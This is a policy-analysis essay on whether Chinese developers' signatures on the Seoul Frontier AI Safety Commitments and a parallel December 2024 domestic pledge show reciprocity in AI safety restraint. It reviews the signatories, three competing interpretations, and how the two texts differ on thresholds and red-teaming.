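# Chinese developers' signatures on frontier AI safety commitments as evidence of reciprocity

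## The two sets of pledges and the companies that signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary pledges by AI companies to assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a similar domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the December 2024 commitments). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued that pledge. One company, the Beijing developer Zhipu AI, was an original signatory of both.

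These signatures are relevant to the larger argument about whether China would hold back on AI if other countries did. A signature is easier to examine than a speech about cooperation because it has a name and a date. Its strength as evidence depends partly on who signed what, when, and at whose invitation.

### Why governments went to the companies

The Seoul text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose AI systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Each new leading model raises that threshold. Because the signatories made promises only about frontier models, a company whose best model trails the leaders has some room to argue that the promises do not apply to it. This argument is relevant to Chinese developers. In *DeepSeek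 and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025), at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, judged that they were "clearly producing models at AI's frontier", but also noted that the newest Chinese reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1 when OpenAI had already shown its much stronger successor, o3.

Governments mainly worry that people might misuse these models, for instance to build weapons, and that the models might act against their developers' intentions. The first international summit on such risks met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* describes fierce opposition to inviting China, but the country sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology and signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States. But the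 declaration was an agreement among states, and it placed no specific duties on the companies that train the models.

Company pledges were a quick way to fill that gap, and the US administration had already secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and eight more in September. The White House (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action", meaning that companies could be held to them while officials worked on rules. At Bletchley, some developers also promised governments earlier access to their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counts eight companies that agreed to "deepen" access to future models before release, and calls that group Western-centric.

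According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment, and Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access. So a few weeks before the Seoul summit, there was already reason, unrelated to China, to doubt that leading developers would keep their voluntary pledges.

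Diplomacy was another reason to approach companies. The US and Chinese governments had made little progress on joint rules for frontier AI. As of January 2025, Singer could identify only one agreement that had gained real traction, between Presidents Biden and Xi, on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. By his account, the British and South Korean governments tried to build an international consensus by engaging with developers directly. He saw voluntary commitments as a minimum that governments might later replace with something firmer.

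### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies were on the list when the summit opened. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives their home countries. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics were from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China.

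Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework would set out how the company assesses severe risks and the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it.

Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Singer writes that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once it was clear to them that the pledge needed support from the world's other major AI power. He infers that the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. He may be right, but the inference is hard to check because he does not name the companies or report their answers.

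The hosts gave prominence to Zhipu, the only Chinese company that had signed. The UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names Zhipu in the second paragraph, ahead of every American company. It also quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" and on aligning AI systems with human values. Zhang did not mention thresholds or say that Zhipu's promise depended on others keeping theirs. Most of the Western executives quoted in the announcement were just as general.

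China's government had a smaller part in the week. The Hindu reported, citing a South Korean presidential official, that China would stay out of the leaders' virtual session on 21 May but was expected at the ministers' meeting the next day. The announcement of the company pledges quotes no Chinese official, but this isn't very significant, since the only ministers it quotes are from the two host countries.

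The list grew once, on 7 February 2025, when the UK government added organisations to its page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Magic and Nvidia. They brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. MiniMax makes models that handle text, images and other media, as well as chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. Magic is a Californian start-up working on automated coding, and Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI.

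Companies were due to publish a safety framework by the French summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February. The original 16 had almost nine months to write theirs, while the newcomers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had three days unless they started before they were listed as signatories. It would be unfair to judge those two by whether they had a document ready that week.

### The December 2024 commitments

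By then both companies had signed a pledge at home. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, dates the AIIA's commitments to 24 December 2024. The English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) is dated 1 December, which is probably a placeholder for the month. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, runs the alliance's secretariat and announced the pledge.

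The companies promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test models before release and tell the public about their models' limits and risks. Concordia AI called the pledges the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

Some of the 17 names are hard to recognise in English, because the AIIA listed companies by their legal names and the translation in AGORA renders several literally. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, whose cheap, capable models drew worldwide attention a month later. "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI, and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. "Beijing Volcano Engine" is the cloud computing unit of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

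The signatories, given here under their familiar names, include four start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The big technology groups are Alibaba, its financial affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance. Five are older specialists: iFlytek (speech recognition), SenseTime and Megvii (computer vision), 4Paradigm (machine learning for businesses) and 360 (security). The other two signatories, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, are state-owned.

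The list includes more companies than are relevant to frontier restraint. A promise from DeepSeek or Alibaba covers models that compete with the best in the world. Megvii made its name in facial recognition, and its signature is better evidence of how widely the AIIA could recruit than of who would hold back a dangerous model. The 17 decisions were also not wholly independent. Alibaba and Tencent are investors in both Zhipu and MiniMax, and all 17 companies signed the same text, which the AIIA had prepared.

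| Companies | Seoul commitments | December 2024 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | Signed |
| Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (Volcano Engine), China Mobile, China Telecom's AI unit, DeepSeek, 4Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Tencent, 360 | Not signed | Signed |
| The other 15 original Seoul signatories | Signed May 2024 | Not signed |
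| Magic, Nvidia | Signed February 2025 | Not signed |
| Moonshot AI, StepFun, Baichuan | Not signed | Not signed |

The two lists include 34 different companies, and only the three Chinese start-ups in the top two rows are on both. Fourteen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed only the Chinese pledge. No Western company signed that pledge, which is unsurprising because it was a domestic initiative.

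Chinese investors and journalists often speak of six "AI tigers", the start-ups they see as the leading domestic challengers to companies like OpenAI. Three of them (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) signed both pledges, and the other three (Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan) signed neither. Moonshot is the most notable absence, since Singer named it together with DeepSeek as a developer of models that could compete with OpenAI's o1. Still, a company's absence is weak evidence that it refused to sign. It may not have been asked, and the AIIA described its 17 companies as the first to sign, which suggests that others could join later.

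The companies also signed in different orders. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the domestic text and joined the international one about six weeks later. Zhipu signed the international text first, seven months before the Chinese pledge existed. It is therefore the only one of the 17 that could have made its first promise without cover from a domestic initiative.

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the head of CAICT led the release of an expanded version of the Chinese text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the session. This network of Chinese institutions had launched in Paris that February as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reports that the new version built on the December 2024 text and added international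 cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks.

### Zhipu

The argument for reciprocity has relied on Zhipu more than on any other Chinese signatory, because for almost nine months it was the only one on the Seoul list. The company began in 2019, incubated by Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Caixin Global (2025), and it develops a family of language models called GLM. By the time of the Seoul summit, its investors included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi. Singer ranked it third by market share among Chinese providers of language models to businesses. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed at Seoul, the US Commerce Department cited national security in adding it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named there. Since July 2025 it has done business abroad as Z.ai.

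The company's circumstances have changed a good deal since it signed. On 8 January 2026 it became the first developer of large language models to go public, raising over HK$4.3 billion (about US$552 million), as Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reported. Its market value passed HK$1 trillion in June after it released GLM-5.2, which ranked second in the world on a web development leaderboard, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). The shares started at HK$116.20, peaked at HK$2,980 on 26 June and had fallen to HK$740 by mid-September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). The company has continued to release models, most recently GLM-5.4 in November (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*,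 2026).

Zhipu's accounts give some idea of what restraint would cost. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan and a net loss of 2.1 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. About 825 million yuan of that revenue came from customers who pay to use Zhipu's models over the internet. Holding back a new model because it had crossed a threshold would hurt this main source of income, and shareholders would see the effect. Zhipu was a private start-up with much less to lose in May 2024, so keeping the promise has probably become more expensive than it looked when the company signed.

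### Reciprocity, cheap talk and costly signals

Whether any of this is evidence of reciprocity depends on what the word means. Reciprocity is restraint that responds to another party's comparable restraint and depends on it continuing. Suppose two neighbours share a thin wall. One stops practising the drums after nine in the evening, and the other starts turning the television down at the same hour. The second neighbour is reciprocating if the television goes back up when the drumming resumes. A neighbour who goes to bed at nine anyway is just as quiet but is not reciprocating, and the drummer can't easily tell the two apart until the drumming resumes.

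Safety pledges raise the same difficulty. A Chinese developer might test its models because Western developers do, because its customers expect it, or because a regulator at home requires it. All three motives produce similar documents, but only the first would give a foreign government reason to think that its own restraint had influenced the developer. Neither the Seoul text nor the Chinese one makes a company's promises conditional on what other companies or countries do, so any evidence of reciprocity has to come from the companies' conduct.

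Cheap talk is a game theory term for a statement that is about as easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. For example, people who have no intention of having dinner say "We must have dinner some time" as readily as those who do. Cheap talk can be true, and it can be useful when both sides want the same thing, as when two friends agree which station exit to meet at and neither gains by misleading the other. It is least informative when the speaker would gain by being believed and then doing something else, which is the usual worry about rivals who promise each other restraint.

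A costly signal is an act that would cost an insincere party more than a sincere one. A used-car dealer's two-year warranty is an example. The warranty costs little if the car is sound and a lot if it is not, so a dealer who knows the car is bad has a reason not to offer it, and the offer is evidence that the car is sound. The buyer would learn nothing from an expense that was equally large for both kinds of dealer. Similarly, a developer that must already test its models for a regulator concedes little by promising to test them.

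A company risks little by signing a voluntary pledge, though critics can quote the pledge against it if it then does nothing. An insincere company stands to lose more by publishing a framework with thresholds that outsiders can check, and more still by withholding a profitable model. This is as true of OpenAI or Meta as of Zhipu.

The signatories are companies, so their signatures don't directly show whether China is willing to match safety restraint abroad. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* raises a similar question about CnAISDA, asking whether the network signals a serious national commitment or is "mostly talk". What the pledges show about China's willingness depends on whether the Chinese text commits signatories to the same restraint as the Seoul one, whether the Chinese state backed the companies, whether the companies did what they promised, and whether their conduct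 has varied with what others did. The same standard has to apply to Western signatories, or a failure common to the whole industry could be mistaken for a Chinese one.

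## Three readings of what the signatures mean

Analysts of Chinese AI policy have interpreted the pledges, or Chinese safety statements in general, in three ways. Some see them as a real step towards matching what Western companies had promised (the matching reading). Others think they mainly serve goals that China and its companies would pursue anyway, such as a place in global governance or the confidence of foreign customers (the other-motives reading). Sceptics think they are easy to make and should not change American policy (the cheap-talk reading).

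The three readings overlap. The 17 companies may have signed for different reasons, and a company's reasons may differ from its government's. Singer made a detailed case for matching in January 2025 and later that year co-wrote two of the main sources for the other-motives reading.

### The pledges as a matching move

Singer noted that once the 17 Chinese companies had signed their domestic pledge, most of the companies making powerful generative models, Chinese or Western, had signed either that pledge or the Seoul commitments. He found the two texts similar, and in places identical, and concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones.

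If Chinese companies wanted to match their Western peers, though, they could have signed the Seoul text. Singer argues that a governance idea needs distinctively Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy in Chinese policymaking, so China often launches its own project first, in what he calls "Party-speak", and moves towards the foreign version later. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which sets out China's vision for governing AI internationally. China launched it two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and has since treated the two as complementary. If the same thing happened with company pledges, the AIIA's text let Chinese developers adopt a foreign practice without appearing to take foreign instructions.

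Later events fit this argument only in part. Singer wrote on 28 January 2025 that more Chinese signatures at the Paris summit could help lay the groundwork for a global industry consensus. MiniMax and 01.AI then joined the Seoul list after signing the domestic commitments, which is the order he described. But 14 of the domestic signatories have not joined the Seoul list, and Zhipu joined it before signing the domestic commitments. The Bletchley precedent is a single case, and the declaration required little of companies. A government about to sign a foreign text might publish its own beforehand just to improve its bargaining position.

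*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a looser version of the same process. It presents the December 2024 commitments as a case of foreign safety ideas spreading into China without a treaty, because people there found them useful "on the basis of its own national interest". This is good evidence of convergence but weaker evidence of reciprocity. A company that adopts a practice because it suits China has no particular reason to drop it, or to take it further, when an American company does.

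One line in the preamble to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) supports the matching reading: the signatories understand that "self-discipline commitments are key to earning the trust of the global community". A purely domestic pledge had no need to mention the global community, so its drafters presumably had foreign readers in mind. It is less clear what they wanted from those readers. Trust might lead a rival government to show restraint of its own, or a foreign customer to buy the product. The preamble also speaks of seizing "development opportunities" and of using safety to support high-quality development, which sounds at least as much like an appeal to customers as to governments.

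Small signs suggest that the companies wanted people to notice their promises. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* (2025) credits Chinese companies with being willing to commit publicly at home and abroad, but notes that the details of implementation remained unclear. It also records that at a Beijing conference in June 2024, a few weeks after the summit, Zhipu's chief executive drew attention to the Seoul signature. He evidently thought that mentioning it to a largely Chinese audience would help the company.

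Singer concluded that companies on both sides could put up "temporary scaffolding", meaning shared working rules that would hold until governments built something permanent. He didn't claim that Chinese companies would restrain themselves only if American ones did, and he didn't test that in his article.

Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, has gone further and made the case for China as a whole. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion piece for Time, he argued against the idea that China doesn't care about safety and that America therefore needn't either. He cited a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, mandatory safety assessments before release, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market. These measures take more effort than signing a commitment. But China took them under its own rules and for its own reasons,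 and Tse complains that the United States has failed to respond, so his evidence can't show how China responds to the United States.

The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the common American belief that China would keep going if the United States slowed down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He is plainly predicting reciprocity, but the slowdown has not happened, and the pledges can support his prediction only indirectly.

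### The pledges as a means to other ends

People who favour the other-motives reading believe that benefits that don't depend on American restraint explain the signatures well enough. They don't have to think the signatories are insincere.

One such benefit is standing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest studied the CnAISDA network through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They concluded that the Communist Party's support for it might come largely from "aspirations for global participation" and less from deep concern about safety. They described the network as the leadership's "passport" to important conversations. It showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models, and it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Its name also varied with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

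Singer and colleagues also thought that the experts leading CnAISDA were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and had used the party's interest in diplomacy to get the institution built. The party may therefore value CnAISDA as a diplomatic convenience while the experts value it as a safety project. In October 2025 the three judged in AI Frontiers that frontier safety came second to development and growth in both China's domestic policy and its diplomacy. They said a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence of concern among China's leaders, and named compliance with the company pledges as a key indicator.

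Applying the argument about CnAISDA to the pledges requires an extra step, because the party's reasons for supporting a diplomatic network may differ from Alibaba's reasons for signing a list of promises seven months after Seoul. The argument applies most naturally to the 2025 commitments framework, which CnAISDA presented at an international conference and which added a passage on international cooperation. It applies least well to Zhipu's signature in May 2024, before the network existed.

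A better explanation for the companies' signatures may be that they expected regulation. Singer recounts that in 2019 and 2020 AIIA working groups, led by officials from CAICT, made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge on self-discipline. Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes later built on those recommendations. Any company that remembered this had reason to treat the AIIA's next pledge as a preview of regulation. The timing also fits this explanation. Concordia AI reports that in July 2024 a major party meeting called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and nobody yet knew what form they would take. Developers of public chatbots already had to register them and give regulators access before release. Signing in December would have added little to such a company's obligations and might have earned it some goodwill, or a say in what followed.

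Western companies had a similar incentive, since the White House presented its 2023 commitments as a bridge to regulation. If signing in anticipation of regulation makes a Chinese company's signature worthless as evidence, an American company's signature is worthless for the same reason.

Foreign customers are another audience. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, made this point in DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026, where Xi Jinping's speech gave AI risks unusual prominence. Lu wrote that decision makers in Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. As the models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns, particularly in markets where adoption will affect the competition with American companies. Lu left open whether the shift was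 "strategic or opportunistic" and whether action would follow. A speech would look the same in either case, though a strategic shift would presumably outlast the effort to win foreign customers and an opportunistic one might not.

Two other contributors to DigiChina's forum found similar mixtures of motive. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected tighter rules on what Chinese developers may release, but thought Beijing was not ready to give up open-source models while their popularity could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies discussed reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of those models. She could not tell whether the idea came from worry about the models' behaviour or about leaking know-how. If China imposed such limits to protect know-how, an American official might easily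 mistake them for restraint.

On this reading, China's safety policy should follow its own circumstances. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that the balance between control and growth has shifted since 2017 with China's view of its technological and economic position. That gives Beijing a reason, unrelated to American conduct, to tighten or relax its policy. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan expects each country to reduce risks because it thinks its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does", and considers binding reciprocal action unlikely.

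This reading is fairly hopeful, because if China tests its models for its own reasons, the tests are just as useful to everyone else and don't stop when US policy changes. But the reading removes one argument for American restraint, which is that China would reciprocate.

An exchange in September 2026 seemed to support Sheehan's reading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a worldwide pacing of frontier development that would require cooperation with China. China's Foreign Ministry responded with a sharp rebuke, according to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026). In the same period, Beijing released its own updated risk framework, The News International reported in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said in that article that China regarded AI as a "core sovereignty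 capability" and would not accept a pause that American companies had shaped. So China continued its safety work while refusing to coordinate its pace with anyone. The refusal is slightly weaker evidence for Sheehan's reading than it looks, because Amodei had also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Lim attributes China's position to Beijing's desire for an equal role in setting standards, and a government could want that and still be willing to match restraint on terms it had helped to write.

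The other-motives reading is hard to prove wrong because almost any public promise brings some standing or reassures some customer. It is useful only if a critic can name something that companies or officials would do if they cared only about those benefits but would not do if they were matching others.

### The pledges as cheap talk

The most forceful sceptic is Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who previously worked on AI policy at the State Department. In *Red Lines* (2026), he calls some advocates of cooperation with Beijing "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party treats AI safety, which he says is as "an instrument of state power".

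Remler argues that a Chinese developer cannot reliably make any promise that the party might later want it to break, because the party tolerates no independent centres of power and Chinese law obliges every company to assist with intelligence work. He also considers the word "safety" ambiguous. Chinese rules require models to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse content that threatens the state, and he argues that China leaves the term undefined abroad to hide this political meaning. Finally, he writes that some of China's AI companies have joined international pledges to curb the misuse of their models for bioweapons, but "have implemented few if any safeguards". He bases this partly on their technical papers, none of which mentions testing for biological risks.

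That last passage bears most directly on the signatures, but it is narrower than the cheap-talk reading requires. It concerns biological weapons and doesn't name the Seoul commitments, though it plausibly refers to them. A missing test report is also weaker evidence than a missing test, because a company may test without publishing the results. Remler's policy advice clearly fits the reading, however. He wants the US Commerce Department to assess important Chinese models within 72 hours of release and judge them by their capabilities, so a developer's signature would not affect the assessment.

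Remler also found that refusals to answer harmful biology questions collapsed in several Chinese models when their developers moved to reasoning models, and recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the problem. He infers that the developers adjust safety measures to match published scores. If so, a pledge that nobody outside the company can check would change very little. But the finding also suggests that Chinese developers respond to foreign and domestic scrutiny, which an American official could use without relying on their pledges.

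The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, shares some of these doubts. Its *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists, and considers key parts of the state's approach to safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". It still says that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. Elsewhere the China Media Project warns that the Trump administration's retreat from AI safety may dismay experts but does not make the Chinese leadership's rhetoric "more sincere". The same caution applies to reciprocity, since China can look more restrained simply because the United States has become less so.

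A co-author of an academic paper on Chinese AI regulation makes a conditional version of the argument in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a late 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The author doesn't expect American leaders to take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than xAI, a developer the author plainly regards as a low bar. But the author thinks a binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's SB 53 might help bring the United States back to negotiations.

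The LessWrong post uses the distinction between cheap talk and costly signals properly, since it names something that would change the author's mind. But it also argues that such a law would plainly serve the party's interests, because a global catastrophe would hurt China too. If China had good reasons to pass the law anyway, the law would show that its companies were under restraint, without showing that this was a response to anyone else's restraint.

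The cheap-talk reading has two further problems. First, Western signatories may have done little better. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the failure to publish safety frameworks was not specific to Chinese companies, so that failure does not by itself make Chinese signatures less meaningful than Western ones. Second, talk can be informative when it is detailed. Sheehan agrees that American officials cannot take Chinese assurances at their word, but he thinks a sustained dialogue often reveals whether the other side has put serious thought and work into a risk. Someone who has never tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, will struggle to discuss such testing in depth. The pledges contain little of this detail, so published frameworks and test results would have to supply it.

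The sceptics' reading may also be going out of date. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from December, argues that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a minor concern. Chinese and American companies gave up little by signing in 2024, but ignoring those commitments could come to harm them.

### Wording, state involvement, compliance and response to others

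The three readings differ on the wording of the Chinese pledge, the state's involvement in it, whether the companies comply, and how they respond to what others do. The predictions below are inferred from each position because its holders have not stated them in this form.

| | Matching | Other motives | Cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The Chinese text includes the most demanding Seoul promises, especially thresholds | The text follows Seoul where this suits domestic policy and drops promises that might slow growth | The text states broad aims that outsiders can't check |
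| State involvement | The state lets companies align with foreign peers, or helps them to | The state uses the pledge to prepare rules or to gain influence abroad | The state endorses the pledge but does not enforce it |
| Compliance | Companies keep their promises about as well as foreign signatories do | Companies keep the promises that regulators or customers care about | Companies publish statements but change little else |
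| Response to others | Restraint grows when foreign restraint grows, and weakens when it weakens | Restraint follows China's own interests | Public statements may change, but practice does not |

Wording is the easiest of these to examine but probably the least decisive, since a company can copy a promise without meaning to keep it. An omission is more informative. Singer, who made the case for matching, observed that the Seoul text centres on red lines in a way the Chinese one does not. He suggested that Beijing wanted AI to support the economy and was wary of seeming to overregulate, which is an other-motives explanation.

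State involvement is harder to interpret because it can support opposite conclusions. Singer thinks a ministry's backing lends the promises weight, since Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Remler thinks the party's power over companies is a reason to discount their promises. Both could be right about that power, since the state could use it to make companies either keep or break their word. How much weight the pledge deserves therefore depends on whether officials have used that power to enforce it.

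Compliance should distinguish the cheap-talk reading from the other two, but it can't easily distinguish reciprocity from other motives, because either can lead a company to run the same safety tests. Broken promises are also ambiguous, since a company that was reciprocating might decide not to publish its framework if Western signatories failed to publish theirs. The order of events therefore matters, as does comparison with companies elsewhere.

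Only the response to a change in someone else's restraint tests reciprocity directly, and the autumn of 2026 did not provide a good test. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). President Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. China turned down an American company's proposal, but the US government opposed the proposal too, so there was no American restraint for China to match.

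## How closely the Chinese pledge matches the Seoul text

AI Frontiers wrote that the December 2024 commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones, and Singer thought much the same. Most of the resemblance comes from a single paragraph of the Seoul text, which lists "current best practices" such as testing models for weaknesses and reporting their limits. The Chinese pledge follows that list fairly closely. In AGORA's copy, the list is followed by eight numbered paragraphs on severe risks, which contain the thresholds and the promise to stop. The pledge follows these only in places.

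| Subject | Seoul commitments | December 2024 commitments | 2025 commitments framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with special attention to large ones | Same |
| Risk assessment | Across the model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Risk management throughout development and deployment | Same |
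| Thresholds for severe risk | Companies set them, explain them and give examples | None, but companies define "realistic" risk baselines | Same |
| Promise to stop | No development or deployment if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None | None |
| Company safety framework | Published by the French summit (February 2025) | None, but companies disclose their safety measures, with no date | Same |
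| Responsibility | Companies assign roles and resources | A designated leader and specialised teams | Same |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | Before each release or update, with a focus on general abilities and five fields of use | Same |
| Data security | No separate promise | Protection against data poisoning, encryption, access controls | Same |
| Infrastructure security | Safeguards for unreleased model weights | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident response | Same |
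| Open-source releases | No separate promise | "Appropriate" safety measures | Same |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limits, appropriate and inappropriate uses | Capabilities, fields of use, limits, potential risks | Same |
| Research | Societal risks of frontier AI | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Examples removed, misuse in high-risk scenarios added |
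| International cooperation | Work towards information sharing, contribute to international standards | None | Join global dialogues, share experience of managing risks |

### Shared promises

The two texts come closest on risk management across a model's life. Signatories of both promise to look for risks during development and at release, and to have a process for reducing them. The Chinese pledge is slightly more concrete about responsibility, since each company must name a leader for AI safety, while a Seoul signatory need only assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Both groups promise to publish what their models can and cannot do and, in nearly the same words, to use AI to address society's greatest problems.

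The two pledges appear to differ on the purpose of red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singer writes that companies on both lists promised it in order to identify severe threats. That is true of the Seoul signatories, but in AGORA's copy of the Chinese pledge, the companies promise "to rigorously test AI models" before release, and for large models they give priority to understanding, reasoning, decision-making and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities mostly concern whether a product works reliably. Such tests ought to catch a medical chatbot that gets dosages wrong, but they might miss a model that can explain how to grow a pathogen, because the companies haven't promised to test for that.

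The Seoul signatories also promised external red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. The Chinese pledge includes neither, so a company could fulfill its testing promise with internal tests alone.

Some descriptions make the match look closer than it is. For example, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes the Chinese companies as promising continuous testing that includes "alignment checks" (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). AGORA's copy of the pledge contains no such promise.

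### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Besides setting thresholds and promising to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below them, the Seoul signatories agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples. They also agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and to monitor how close a model was to crossing a threshold.

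The Chinese pledge contains no equivalent commitment to withhold a dangerous model. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model gives an amateur workable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and that no safeguard reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory whose thresholds cover biological weapons has promised not to release the model. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge has promised to test the model, have a process for reducing risks and inform the public of potential risks, but it could do all of this and still release the model.

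The Chinese pledge, made seven months after the Seoul commitments, includes lifecycle risk assessment but not risk thresholds. The drafters can hardly have overlooked the thresholds. The UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments quoted Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, calling both measures "the cores" of raising safety for frontier AI.

The best argument that some kind of threshold survived rests on the "realistic safety risk baselines" in the first of the six points. In English, "realistic" suggests a standard that companies can comfortably meet. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which prints the clause in both languages, has slightly different wording in Chinese, where the baselines must fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求). Under that wording, a company could reasonably decide that it needed a limit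 on dangerous capabilities.

CAICT, which drafted the December 2024 commitments, has used the word "baseline" in a strong and a weak sense. Its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, applies the word to OpenAI's framework for severe risks, which CAICT describes as allowing deployment only of models rated medium risk or lower. Elsewhere, the report uses it for an ordinary set of security requirements that developers fix at the design stage. A signatory could therefore treat its baseline as a threshold, but the pledge does not require this and attaches no consequence to falling short.

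The Seoul promise also has weaknesses. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold commercially sensitive details, and it may change its approach if it publicly explains why. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Still, the Seoul text requires thresholds that can be checked, so a critic can compare a company's published threshold with its test results. A critic can do little to check a baseline that the company has never had to publish.

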